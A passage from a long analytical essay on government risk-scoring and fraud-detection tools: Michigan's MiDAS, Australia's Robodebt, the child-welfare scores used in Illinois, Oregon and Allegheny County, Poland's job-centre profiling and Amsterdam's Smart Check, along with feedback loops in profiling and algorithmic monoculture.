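Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a similar result from the state auditor, who found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. As with health insurers' refusals, appeals alone are a poor guide to the overall error rate, but the state's own review did not depend on who appealed. Together, the two results make a strong case that most of the automatic findings were false. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations,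 which kept some from appealing in time.

The penalties could be far larger than the benefits in dispute. Bridge Michigan reported on Jason Doss, a 37-year-old from the Detroit suburbs. By February 2017 the agency had taken more than $14,000 from his pay and said he still owed nearly $70,000, including a penalty of more than $62,000 and over $7,000 in interest. The agency was still collecting debts created by the automatic findings about a year and a half after those findings ended, and it took its latest payment from Doss the day after settling a federal lawsuit over the system.

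The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several of the accused had brought that lawsuit. The settlement, described in Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017), required the agency to reform its fraud checks, and more than 35,000 people expected to have fraud findings reversed.

Compensation took much longer. In another case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants sued in 2015 because the state had seized wages and tax refunds without giving them a fair chance to respond. The state fought the case until 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could seek damages. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

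The settlement covered only people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015, so many of the 40,000 people accused got nothing from it. Divided among all of them, it would have come to $500 each before legal fees.

### How the two systems ended, and who answered for them

Both governments eventually stopped the automatic decisions, but at very different speeds.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
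|---|---|---|
| Automatic decisions | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| Time from clear warning to end | Almost five years after the first legal advice; nearly three after the public outcry | Ended in the year claimants sued, but collection continued into 2017 |
| What ended it | The Solicitor-General's advice and the Amato case | The state stopped automatic findings during the legal challenges; the 2017 settlement added reforms |
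| Main costs of undoing it | About A$751 million in refunds and up to A$660.5 million in settlements | Refunds and a $20 million settlement |
| Findings against individuals by 2026 | Two officials found seriously corrupt; 12 found in breach of the public service code | The *Bauserman* settlement made none |

Robodebt also cost the government more than it saved. According to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved about A$406 million but cost A$971 million to run and wind back, a net loss of about A$565 million before the second settlement. The New Daily now puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

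Australia went further than Michigan in naming the people responsible. A public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who had led Human Services, accounted for 12 of the breaches, including failing to make sure the department sought legal advice (SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*).

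The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared, but ministers can fail in their duty without meeting the legal test for corruption.

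The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Both had made important admissions under its investigative powers, but a criminal court could not use those admissions, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt.

In Michigan, the *Bauserman* plaintiffs sued the agency, not its managers. The state paid the $20 million settlement, which did not determine whether any official was personally at fault.

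## Screening tools that agencies withdrew

Robodebt and MiDAS lasted until legal challenges forced governments to act, but many agencies have given up tools with less resistance. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) describes research on 61 cancelled government projects in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that critics wanted to end and found that their owners had abandoned 24. These counts do not measure how often agencies drop tools, because the researchers sought out cancelled or contested systems. They do show that delegation can be reversed, as it also was when the Dutch government gave up SyRI and former supporters of pretrial risk scores turned against them.

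### Child-abuse prediction in Illinois and Oregon

George Sheldon took over the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services in 2015, after a series of child deaths. He hired Eckerd Connects, a nonprofit he had worked with closely in Florida (Miller, 2017, *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*). Eckerd and a partner company searched the department's files and gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100. The $366,000 program was central to Sheldon's promised reforms. His successor, Beverly Walker, ended it in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Chicago Tribune, *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*).

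Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software* reports that the Illinois tool gave 4,100 children a 90% chance of death or serious injury and another 369 a 100% chance, but did not flag two young children who died. Taken literally, the 90% scores meant that almost 3,700 of the 4,100 children would be killed or badly hurt. Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune story* replied that a score measured how closely a case resembled past tragedies, not the probability of another. It conceded that the wording on the state's website was confusing and said that the state had supplied faulty data.

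Missing two deaths is weak evidence against any tool that predicts rare events. The inflated scores were a better reason to stop using it, since staff could not treat thousands of children as almost certain victims. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker's department turned instead to improving how it indexed and linked investigations, and considered asking lawmakers to let it keep records of unproven allegations.

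Oregon's reasons for withdrawing its tool are harder to establish. In 2018 its Department of Human Services began scoring reports of child abuse with a tool inspired by one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers could disregard the score. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported research showing that the Pennsylvania tool had at first flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. On May 19, the Oregon department's deputy director told staff that it would stop using its tool by the end of June (Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022)).

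Oregon officials said that a new process would lead to better and more racially equitable decisions (Ho and Burke, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, 2022). A spokesman gave a more practical reason, that the algorithm did not fit the state's screening process (Tech Newsday, *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System*, 2022). The published evidence of bias concerned another agency's tool, and it is unclear how much that evidence influenced Oregon's decision.

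Oregon also kept using a formal tool rather than returning to unaided clinical judgment. It replaced its automated score with Structured Decision Making, a set of assessments that workers complete by hand and whose questions they can read. About two-thirds of states use a version of the Structured Decision Making risk tool, according to a review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

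### Poland's secret profiles

From 2014, every Polish job center had to profile unemployed people, replacing an earlier system based on broad target groups, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020). Staff interviewed each person using a computer, which gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and placed the person in one of three categories. The category determined what help they could apply for, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights.

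The government kept the method confidential, so people could not learn how their answers affected the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, got the questions published, but the scoring rules were released only after a court judgment (HIIG, a Berlin research institute). Poland's human rights commissioner also challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, objecting that the law allowed the use of personal data without adequate safeguards (*The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*).

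The Tribunal found a procedural breach of data protection standards, and a later government withdrew profiling in 2019, showing that even a compulsory national tool could be removed after five years. The ruling did not depend on whether the categories were accurate or helped anyone find work.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by three news organizations. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a tool to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a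 year.

For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so that staff could see what raised a score. The model used 15 factors, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, and the city gave journalists several versions of the model to test.

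Developers trained the tool on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports points out that more than half of these cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The data also contained any bias in how caseworkers had judged those cases.

The city then had to decide what a fair model would equalize. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version show how much that choice mattered.

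| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalize the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

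Improving one measure can worsen another. Suppose the model still flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants but wrongly flagged only 13.7% of them, the same share as for Dutch applicants. About 26% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would then be wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants, so the gap in the last row would widen from 6 percentage points to 14. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew when the city corrected the model.

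### Bias before and after the correction

The city tested the first version in 2022 on recent applications. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To reduce the bias they found, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases of non-Western applicants who had merited investigation and more to cases of those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data.

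The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model | Almost equal | Men, as before |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers and most of its bias by nationality was gone. But the correction had made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group it had not been designed to protect.

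### The claimants' council

The Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed the project most strongly. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. Its members persuaded staff to use fewer factors and leave out age, but after two more meetings the council still opposed the project.

In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city was also looking for serious errors, so it hoped to find problems in more than 3% of applications. The figure still supports the council's concern that the tool would examine many honest people to find a small amount of fraud.

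The City of Amsterdam went ahead. Its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credit the council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but do not mention its request to stop. The elected city council had little say either, since its members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to launch.

In January 2024 the city dissolved the Participation Council after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024)). The decision does not mention Smart Check. Claimants had been able to change the design of the model but had no power to stop the model itself.

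### The pilot and the decision to stop

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, an employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on benefits.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain. With so few applications, some of the difference between women and men may have been due to chance, but the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

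The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who headed social affairs for the city, stopped the pilot that November. He later said he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. Amsterdam had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

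After stopping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applicants, although its own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". His criticism is fair, because stopping the model did nothing to correct the caseworkers' bias, and by mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. But officials had set out what the model needed to achieve, tested it and accepted the result. The Dutch tax authority had not done this with its childcare benefits model.

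### The Allegheny tool that stayed

Allegheny County still uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which inspired Oregon's tool. Since August 2016, it has helped hotline staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how it works.

1. The software searches county records on everyone connected with the report, including their earlier contact with child welfare, the criminal justice system and mental health services.
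2. One model estimates the risk that each child will be removed from home, and another the risk of a further report. The software converts both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20.
3. The screener sees only the highest score for any child on either scale. If two siblings score 9 and 18 for removal and 14 and 11 for a further report, the screener sees 18.
4. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the case becomes a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

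After the tool came into use, staff discovered that a technical fault had been entering zeros for some facts about families. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners had done.

Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. The difference was larger when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the families they then visited, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low and 15% of the others, which suggests that screeners had noticed real problems.

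They could do this because they still heard the calls, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The check was far from complete, since they still investigated most of the cases that the fault had wrongly made mandatory. The "correct" score was itself only a prediction. But the study is good evidence that experienced staff can catch some of a tool's errors if they have other information and permission to act on it.

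Defenders of the tool say earlier decisions were inconsistent. Before 2016, screeners declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, according to an older version of Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The department's director, Erin Dalton, argues that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information" (NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*).

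The evaluations partly support this case. Once the tool was in use, social workers opened new cases after 21% of investigations, up from 18%. A Stanford evaluation found a smaller gap between Black and white children in the number of cases opened, but only because more white children had cases. It found no evidence that individual screeners had become more consistent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

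Critics object that the tool learns from public service records, which hold more information about poor and disabled people. The Associated Press found that families cannot learn their scores, so they cannot tell whether a score led to an investigation. In late 2022, several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool after Justice Department lawyers urged them to set out their concerns about bias against disabled people (Associated Press, 2023).

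In 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The lawsuit names only people as defendants, but NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, expects the tool to come under scrutiny if the case goes to trial. The county's website still described the tool as in use in October 2026.

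### What the agencies still had

Offices could still decide cases after each of the four withdrawals. Illinois had used a manual safety assessment since the 1990s, as Illinois DCFS's *Safety Assessment and Family Evaluation (SAFE) Model* explains, and Oregon had a replacement procedure ready. In Poland, job center staff had conducted the profiling interviews, and the centers had allocated help without profiles until 2014.

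Amsterdam could withdraw its tool most easily. Its caseworkers had screened applications until the pilot began, and Smart Check had run for only a few months, too short for the city to reorganize its staff or budget around the model. Groot Wassink therefore did not have to rebuild a department, though he did have to defend the money already spent.

Allegheny County has used its tool for ten years, and every screener hired since August 2016 has worked with its scores from the start. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked in 2020 whether screeners who had never worked without a score would be as good at spotting its mistakes as those who had, and suggested that new staff might need training in reading the underlying records.

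## How separate adoptions add up

An agency that adopts a risk tool, or drops one as Amsterdam did, considers its own caseload, budget and legal duties. It has little reason to ask what would happen if many other agencies did the same. Sensible decisions made separately can therefore produce a system that nobody planned. In the federal courts and prisons, parole officials built a score to make release dates more consistent. A sentencing commission that was short of time borrowed parts of it, and Congress later required another tool for prisoners. An old conviction can now lengthen a person's sentence and then raise the risk rating that helps decide when they get out, although nobody decided that it should count twice.

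### Five mechanisms

Five mechanisms help to explain how tools spread and become hard to remove. None of them works everywhere.

| Mechanism | A case that shows it | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | American car insurers adopted credit scores or risked losing their cheapest customers to rivals | Parole boards have no rivals, and by 1961 only one state had followed Illinois |
| Cover against blame | Kentucky judges spared more people money bail once a law recommended it | Virginia judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion |
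| Budget cuts that assume the tool works | Australia counted on Robodebt's savings in advance, and the savings required keeping staff out of the process | The federal parole board grew from 48 positions to 125 in the years around its adoption of guidelines |
| Use beyond the original purpose | The Sentencing Commission built its criminal history score partly from a parole tool | Allegheny County still uses its score for the hotline decisions it was built for |
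| Writing the tool into law | The First Step Act requires a risk tool, and the Bureau of Prisons kept using faulty weights until officials approved new ones | Polish law made profiling compulsory, but the government withdrew it after five years |

Competition is the strongest of the five where it exists, because a company that gives up the score alone risks losing customers to competitors. But most of the tools in criminal justice and welfare belong to public bodies that cannot lose customers, so competition explains little about those tools.

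Protecting officials from blame can serve good purposes. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, Harcourt (2015) accepts that risk tools "protect political actors" who want to release prisoners, but thinks the harm to racial justice outweighs this advantage. The protection can also weaken over time, as it seems to have done in Kentucky.

Budget cuts do the most damage when they come before anyone has tested the tool, because the agency then needs the savings even if the tool's results are wrong.

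Reusing a risk tool is tempting because building and testing a new one costs money. *History, Race, and Prediction* (Gross, 2008) reports that eight states used the Level of Services Inventory-Revised, a questionnaire, in parole decisions, and that it was also used for other purposes. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) describes judges who cited a "needs" score in sentencing, although its developers had meant it for probation.

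Laws can also make later adoptions easier to defend, because each adoption serves as a precedent for the next. *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (Eaglin, 2019) describes how states put risk assessments into parole guidelines in the 1970s and sentencing guidelines in the 1980s. Advocates of newer tools now argue that prediction is nothing new in sentencing.

### The ratchet effect

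A tool can also change the data that officials use to judge it. Harcourt's main example, in *Against Prediction* (2007), is a city of one million people. One group makes up 20% of the population, and 8% of its members are offenders (carrying drugs, for instance), compared with 6% of everyone else. The police search 10,000 people a year. If they choose at random, they catch 160 offenders from the smaller group and 480 from the larger one. The smaller group accounts for 25% of detections, which is also its true share of offenders.

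Now suppose that the police divide each year's searches according to the previous year's detections.

| Year | Searches of the smaller group | Its detected offenders | Other detected offenders | Its share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 160 | 480 | 25% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 200 | 450 | 31% |
| 3 | 3,077 | 246 | 415 | 37% |
| 4 | 3,721 | 298 | 377 | 44% |
| 5 | 4,414 | 353 | 335 | 51% |

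If *s* is the smaller group's share of detections in year *n*, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (20 / 80) × (8 / 6)ⁿ

The right-hand side grows by a third every year, so the share reaches 82% in year 10 and continues toward 100%. Nobody's behavior has changed, and the group still contains a quarter of the city's offenders.

The police gain little from this. By year 5 they catch 688 people instead of 640, in a city with 64,000 offenders. The burden falls on innocent people in the smaller group, whose chance of being searched rises from 1% in year 1 to 2.2% by year 5. For innocent people in the larger group, the chance drops from 1% to 0.7%.

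In Harcourt's example, the police make a single shift in searches that raises the smaller group's share of detections to 47%. Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* points out that successful searches rise by only 6%. The harm grows when officials treat the new detection figures as a reason for still more searches.

Officials could avoid this mistake by dividing detections by searches. In every row of the table, that gives 8% for the smaller group and 6% for the larger one. The ratchet effect occurs only if the police treat the number of offenders they catch as a measure of how many there are, much as the Dutch tax authority may have done when it added nationality to its model.

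Software can make the same mistake. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves that a system that learns from arrests can keep sending officers back to the same neighborhoods, whatever the true crime rates. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it. The paper also shows how to adjust the system's inputs so that it learns the true rates, so the loop is a design fault rather than an inevitable result of prediction.

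### Economists' objections and Harcourt's reply

Many economists regard profiling as efficient. The leading model, by Knowles, Persico and Todd, assumes that police officers and drivers both act rationally. Barnes (2008) explains in *Against Judgment* that officers first search the group in which more searches succeed. Members of that group then carry drugs less often because they are more likely to get caught. Officers keep shifting searches to that group until searches succeed equally often in both groups and further shifting gains them nothing. On this view, equal success rates suggest that officers want to catch offenders, while a lower rate for a minority suggests prejudice.

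Margalioth's *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) uses similar reasoning to argue that the ratchet depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that extra searches deter nobody. The other is that the police make the obvious mistake of searching both groups. Officers who only wanted to catch offenders would search the higher-offending group alone from the start, which in the example would produce 800 detections in the first year. According to Barnes, Harcourt has conceded that the ratchet is inconsistent with rational choice.

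Harcourt replies that if people do respond to policing, profiling can increase crime. Extra searches of one group mean fewer searches of everyone else, who may then offend more. The result depends on each group's elasticity, the percentage change in its offending divided by the percentage change in how heavily the police search it. In the table below, which uses invented responses, the police move 2,000 searches from the larger group to the smaller one.

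| | Random searches | Smaller group responds weakly | Smaller group responds strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending in the smaller group | 8% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Offending in the larger group | 6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Offenders in the city | 64,000 | 65,400 | 63,400 |
| Offenders the police catch | 640 | 678 | 638 |

The police catch more people when the response is weak, even though crime rises, and slightly fewer when a strong response makes crime fall. The larger group has four times as many members, so a small increase in its offending rate can outweigh a bigger drop in the smaller group's. Harcourt suspects that a poorer group may respond weakly because its members have fewer legal ways to earn a living.

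This reply refutes the claim that profiling is always efficient in reducing crime. It does not show that profiling usually increases crime, because nobody knows the real elasticities, meaning how much each group's offending changes in response to policing. Harcourt admits this, and *Against Prediction* notes that police search data do not contain them. Moskos, a sociologist who reviewed the book, doubts that many white drivers would start carrying drugs because police were stopping more Black drivers. Drug dealing is racially segregated, and a supplier who loses couriers can send more. Shalizi's *Harcourt contra divinationem*, however, concludes from the same lack of knowledge that in every disputed case advocates have given no reason to think profiling helps.

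There is better evidence that some offenders change their methods. *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Harcourt, 2006) cites studies of the metal detectors that airports installed in 1973, which found that hijackings fell sharply but bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose by a larger proportion. Because the detectors screened every passenger, these studies support the general point about adaptation more than any claim about racial groups.

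The efficiency test also omits the harm to innocent people. *Judging Justice* (Chakravarty, 2023) gives numerical examples in which police catch offenders at the lowest cost while deliberately searching more innocent members of one group. Equal success rates therefore cannot prove that the police are unbiased.

Harcourt would replace prediction with random searches. Barnes thinks agencies could keep predicting if they collected unbiased data and measured crime instead of successful searches. A small random sample would help with both proposals because it shows how often people offend when the police have not singled them out. It would also have shown the Dutch tax authority whether non-Dutch parents made more mistakes.

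### When a prediction changes the outcome

The ratchet changes what officials record, but a prediction can also change what people do. A high score may lead to prison, and a person who goes to prison can lose their job and have weaker family ties, either of which may make a new offense more likely. Barabas and colleagues cite a finding by Gupta and others that high bail increased reoffending. If prison has the same effect, a high score would look accurate partly because of the punishment it led to.

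A high score can also prevent the offense it predicts by leading to close supervision, and the forecast then looks like a false alarm. In Virginia, prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years among people near the score's cutoff. The findings on prison sentences therefore differ from those on bail, and neither justifies a general rule.

In other cases, the institution's own actions make the forecast come true. For example, naviHealth's reported targets for nursing-home stays could have this effect. To learn whether such estimates were right, an insurer would need to follow patients after they left, or let some stay as long as their doctors advised without showing anyone the projection.

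All this complicates Meehl's case for formulas, because his comparisons assumed that the forecast did not affect the outcome. It also makes old data a poor guide, because a tool trained on people whom an earlier tool helped to select, supervise or imprison learns partly from the effects of that tool's scores.

### One score, many offices

Suppose five offices each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who apply, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all five wrongly refuse the same person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the five offices share one score, the probability is one in ten.

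| Of 100,000 people who apply to all five | Independent decisions | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People wrongly refused at least once | 40,951 | 10,000 |
| People wrongly refused by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

Each office's error rate is 10% in both columns, so auditing any one office would not reveal the difference. When offices share a score, about 31,000 fewer people are wrongly refused, but the same number of mistakes falls on this smaller group, who then have no other office to turn to.

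When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that monoculture can make decisions worse on average even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. If two firms hire one after the other using the same ranking, and it puts a strong applicant near the bottom, both will miss that person, but a second firm with its own method might not. Each firm may still do best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, so competition can lead both to adopt it even though they would do better on average if neither did.

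Later theory suggests that the loss from monoculture is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounded this loss and concluded that monoculture is "not that bad". *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that firms can do much better if they account for rivals pursuing the same top-ranked applicants.

The first experiments used standard datasets instead of real decisions. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani 2022) reported that models trained on the same data reliably gave bad outcomes to the same people. Results for models adapted from one large general-purpose model were mixed and depended on the method of adaptation.

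*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) was the first large test on real decisions. It covered about 3.4 million people who applied for jobs through pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. The company had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model, and it reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

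On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications for a job. If decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected all four times at that rate. The models recommended 10% of those people for none of the jobs, and the same was true of 4% of people who applied for ten. Some jobs were harder to get than others, but even after accounting for this, the share of people rejected every time was higher than independent decisions would produce, for every number of applications.

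For comparison, they reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every firm rejected matched what chance would predict.

The study shows that rejections clustered, and the comparison suggests that sharing pymetrics as a vendor contributed, but it cannot show how much. The earlier researchers designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about who was weak. Real applicants differ, so even employers with no shared vendor would reject some of the same people.

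Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people usually apply for a limited range of jobs. When the researchers simulated a wider but still realistic range of applications, an applicant needed 25 of them to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. Most people in the data had applied for only one job through pymetrics.

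The study also found disparities in individual jobs that did not show up in the combined figures. American regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, which passes the test. When each job was tested separately, about 11% of positions failed for Black applicants, and those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

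### Does a shared score exclude more people?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have overstated the danger of exclusion. If three people compete for two jobs, one will go without whether or not the firms share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, a person rejected by the first firm may be hired by the second, because the first has already taken its favorite. If nothing is known about the rankings, each person has a one-in-three chance of missing out under either system. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine.

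They give more weight to the objection that sharing one algorithm wastes information. Different methods can correct one another's mistakes and give unfamiliar kinds of candidates a chance. A single system that combined many methods could keep these benefits, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice.

Hedden and Raghavan's main argument depends on a fixed number of jobs. Parole, benefits and insurance often work differently, because an office can refuse everyone above a risk threshold without accepting someone else instead. Hedden and Raghavan agree that with fixed thresholds, separate algorithms would give a person a better chance of success somewhere. The arithmetic of the five offices therefore fits benefit refusals better than hiring. Fraud checks are closer to hiring if an agency can only investigate a set number of cases.

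Institutions already share scores and data in several of the cases described earlier. Many car insurers bought scores from the same two companies, and naviHealth worked for several health insurers. The Dutch tax authority's blacklist could affect both tax returns and benefit claims. But the studies of these cases did not follow the same people across offices, so they do not show how many were refused everywhere. The evidence for monoculture is strongest in hiring, and even there it comes mainly from one vendor.

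### From judging people to managing groups

In 1992 Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon proposed that American punishment had changed as a whole. As Gross describes their thesis, a "new penology" emerged in the 1970s, in which talk of probability and risk increasingly replaced clinical diagnosis and moral judgment. Prisons and parole offices stopped trying to reform each offender or decide what each deserved, and began sorting offenders into groups they could manage efficiently.

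The change also affected what counted as success. A high rate of return to prison is a failure if parole is supposed to reform people, but an expected part of the system if parole is supposed to manage a dangerous group. Feeley and Simon wrote that prison now reduced crime by "rearranging the distribution of offenders in society", without changing offenders or their circumstances.

In *Against Prediction*, Harcourt argues that actuarial methods grew out of a wish to know each prisoner better, and that ideas of personal fault remain in the risk factors. He disputes the idea that officials lost interest in individuals. The federal parole grid supports his view because examiners used a group's record to choose an individual prisoner's release date and could depart from the grid for reasons specific to that prisoner.

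Later tools also fit the thesis badly. Barabas and colleagues describe how developers began adding factors in the 1980s that treatment might change, such as drug use and unemployment, even though these were often less predictive than criminal history. Many agencies now use the results to choose programs for each person. Most of the factors in the federal prison tool can also change during a sentence.

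Eaglin doubts that this is a return of the old ideal. In her account, "rehabilitation" once meant reform and a return to society but now mostly means managing behavior under surveillance. "Danger" and "risk" have also merged, so that a high chance of any new offense can sound like a threat of violence. Her interpretation of legal and political history would be hard to test, but it explains how a treatment program and a system for managing groups could look much the same to the person inside them.

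Gross's history also casts doubt on when the change happened. Alabama's parole board used no risk score in 1940, but it hardly judged each prisoner on his merits. Nearly twice as many Black prisoners as white ones won parole that year, largely because white employers wrote to the board asking for farmhands and servants.

The thesis is most persuasive about what institutions measure. Parole offices, insurers and benefit agencies have all judged themselves by totals that can look good even when individual decisions are wrong. The thesis is less persuasive about how officials decide, because Virginia's judges still considered youth and blame when they had a score.

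The evidence is weakest on whether risk tools helped cause mass imprisonment. The state and federal prison population rose from about 196,000 in 1970 to more than 1.6 million in 2010, and risk tools spread during the same decades. But legislatures were also lengthening sentences, and many states adopted parole tools only in the 1980s and 1990s, when prison populations were already growing. In Virginia, neither risk score increased punishment overall.

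## Warning signs and the difficulty of turning back

The pressures that spread risk tools also affect how long a faulty tool stays in use. The table compares tools by their first documented warning, which is the earliest dated objection or sign of a fault that reached someone who could act on it.

| Tool | Adopted | First warning | Who or what raised it | Stopped or changed | What forced the change |
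|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 | 2014 | Council of State | 2020 | Court ruling |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | 2014 | Government lawyers | 2019 | Solicitor-General's advice and a court case |
| Childcare benefit model, Netherlands | 2013 | 2017 | Tip to the data protection authority | 2018, nationality removed | Unclear |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013 | By 2014 | Internal records of a data fault | 2015 | Lawsuits and federal pressure |
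| PATTERN, US prisons | 2020 | By early 2021 | Justice Department reviewers | 2022, weights corrected | Review required by law |
| Job center profiles, Poland | 2014 | Before 2019 | Rights group and human rights commissioner | 2019 | Constitutional ruling, then a government decision |
| Student grant profile, Netherlands | 2012 | 2023 | Journalists | 2023 | Press reports |
| Rotterdam welfare model | 2017 | 2021 | City auditors | 2021 | The auditors' warning |
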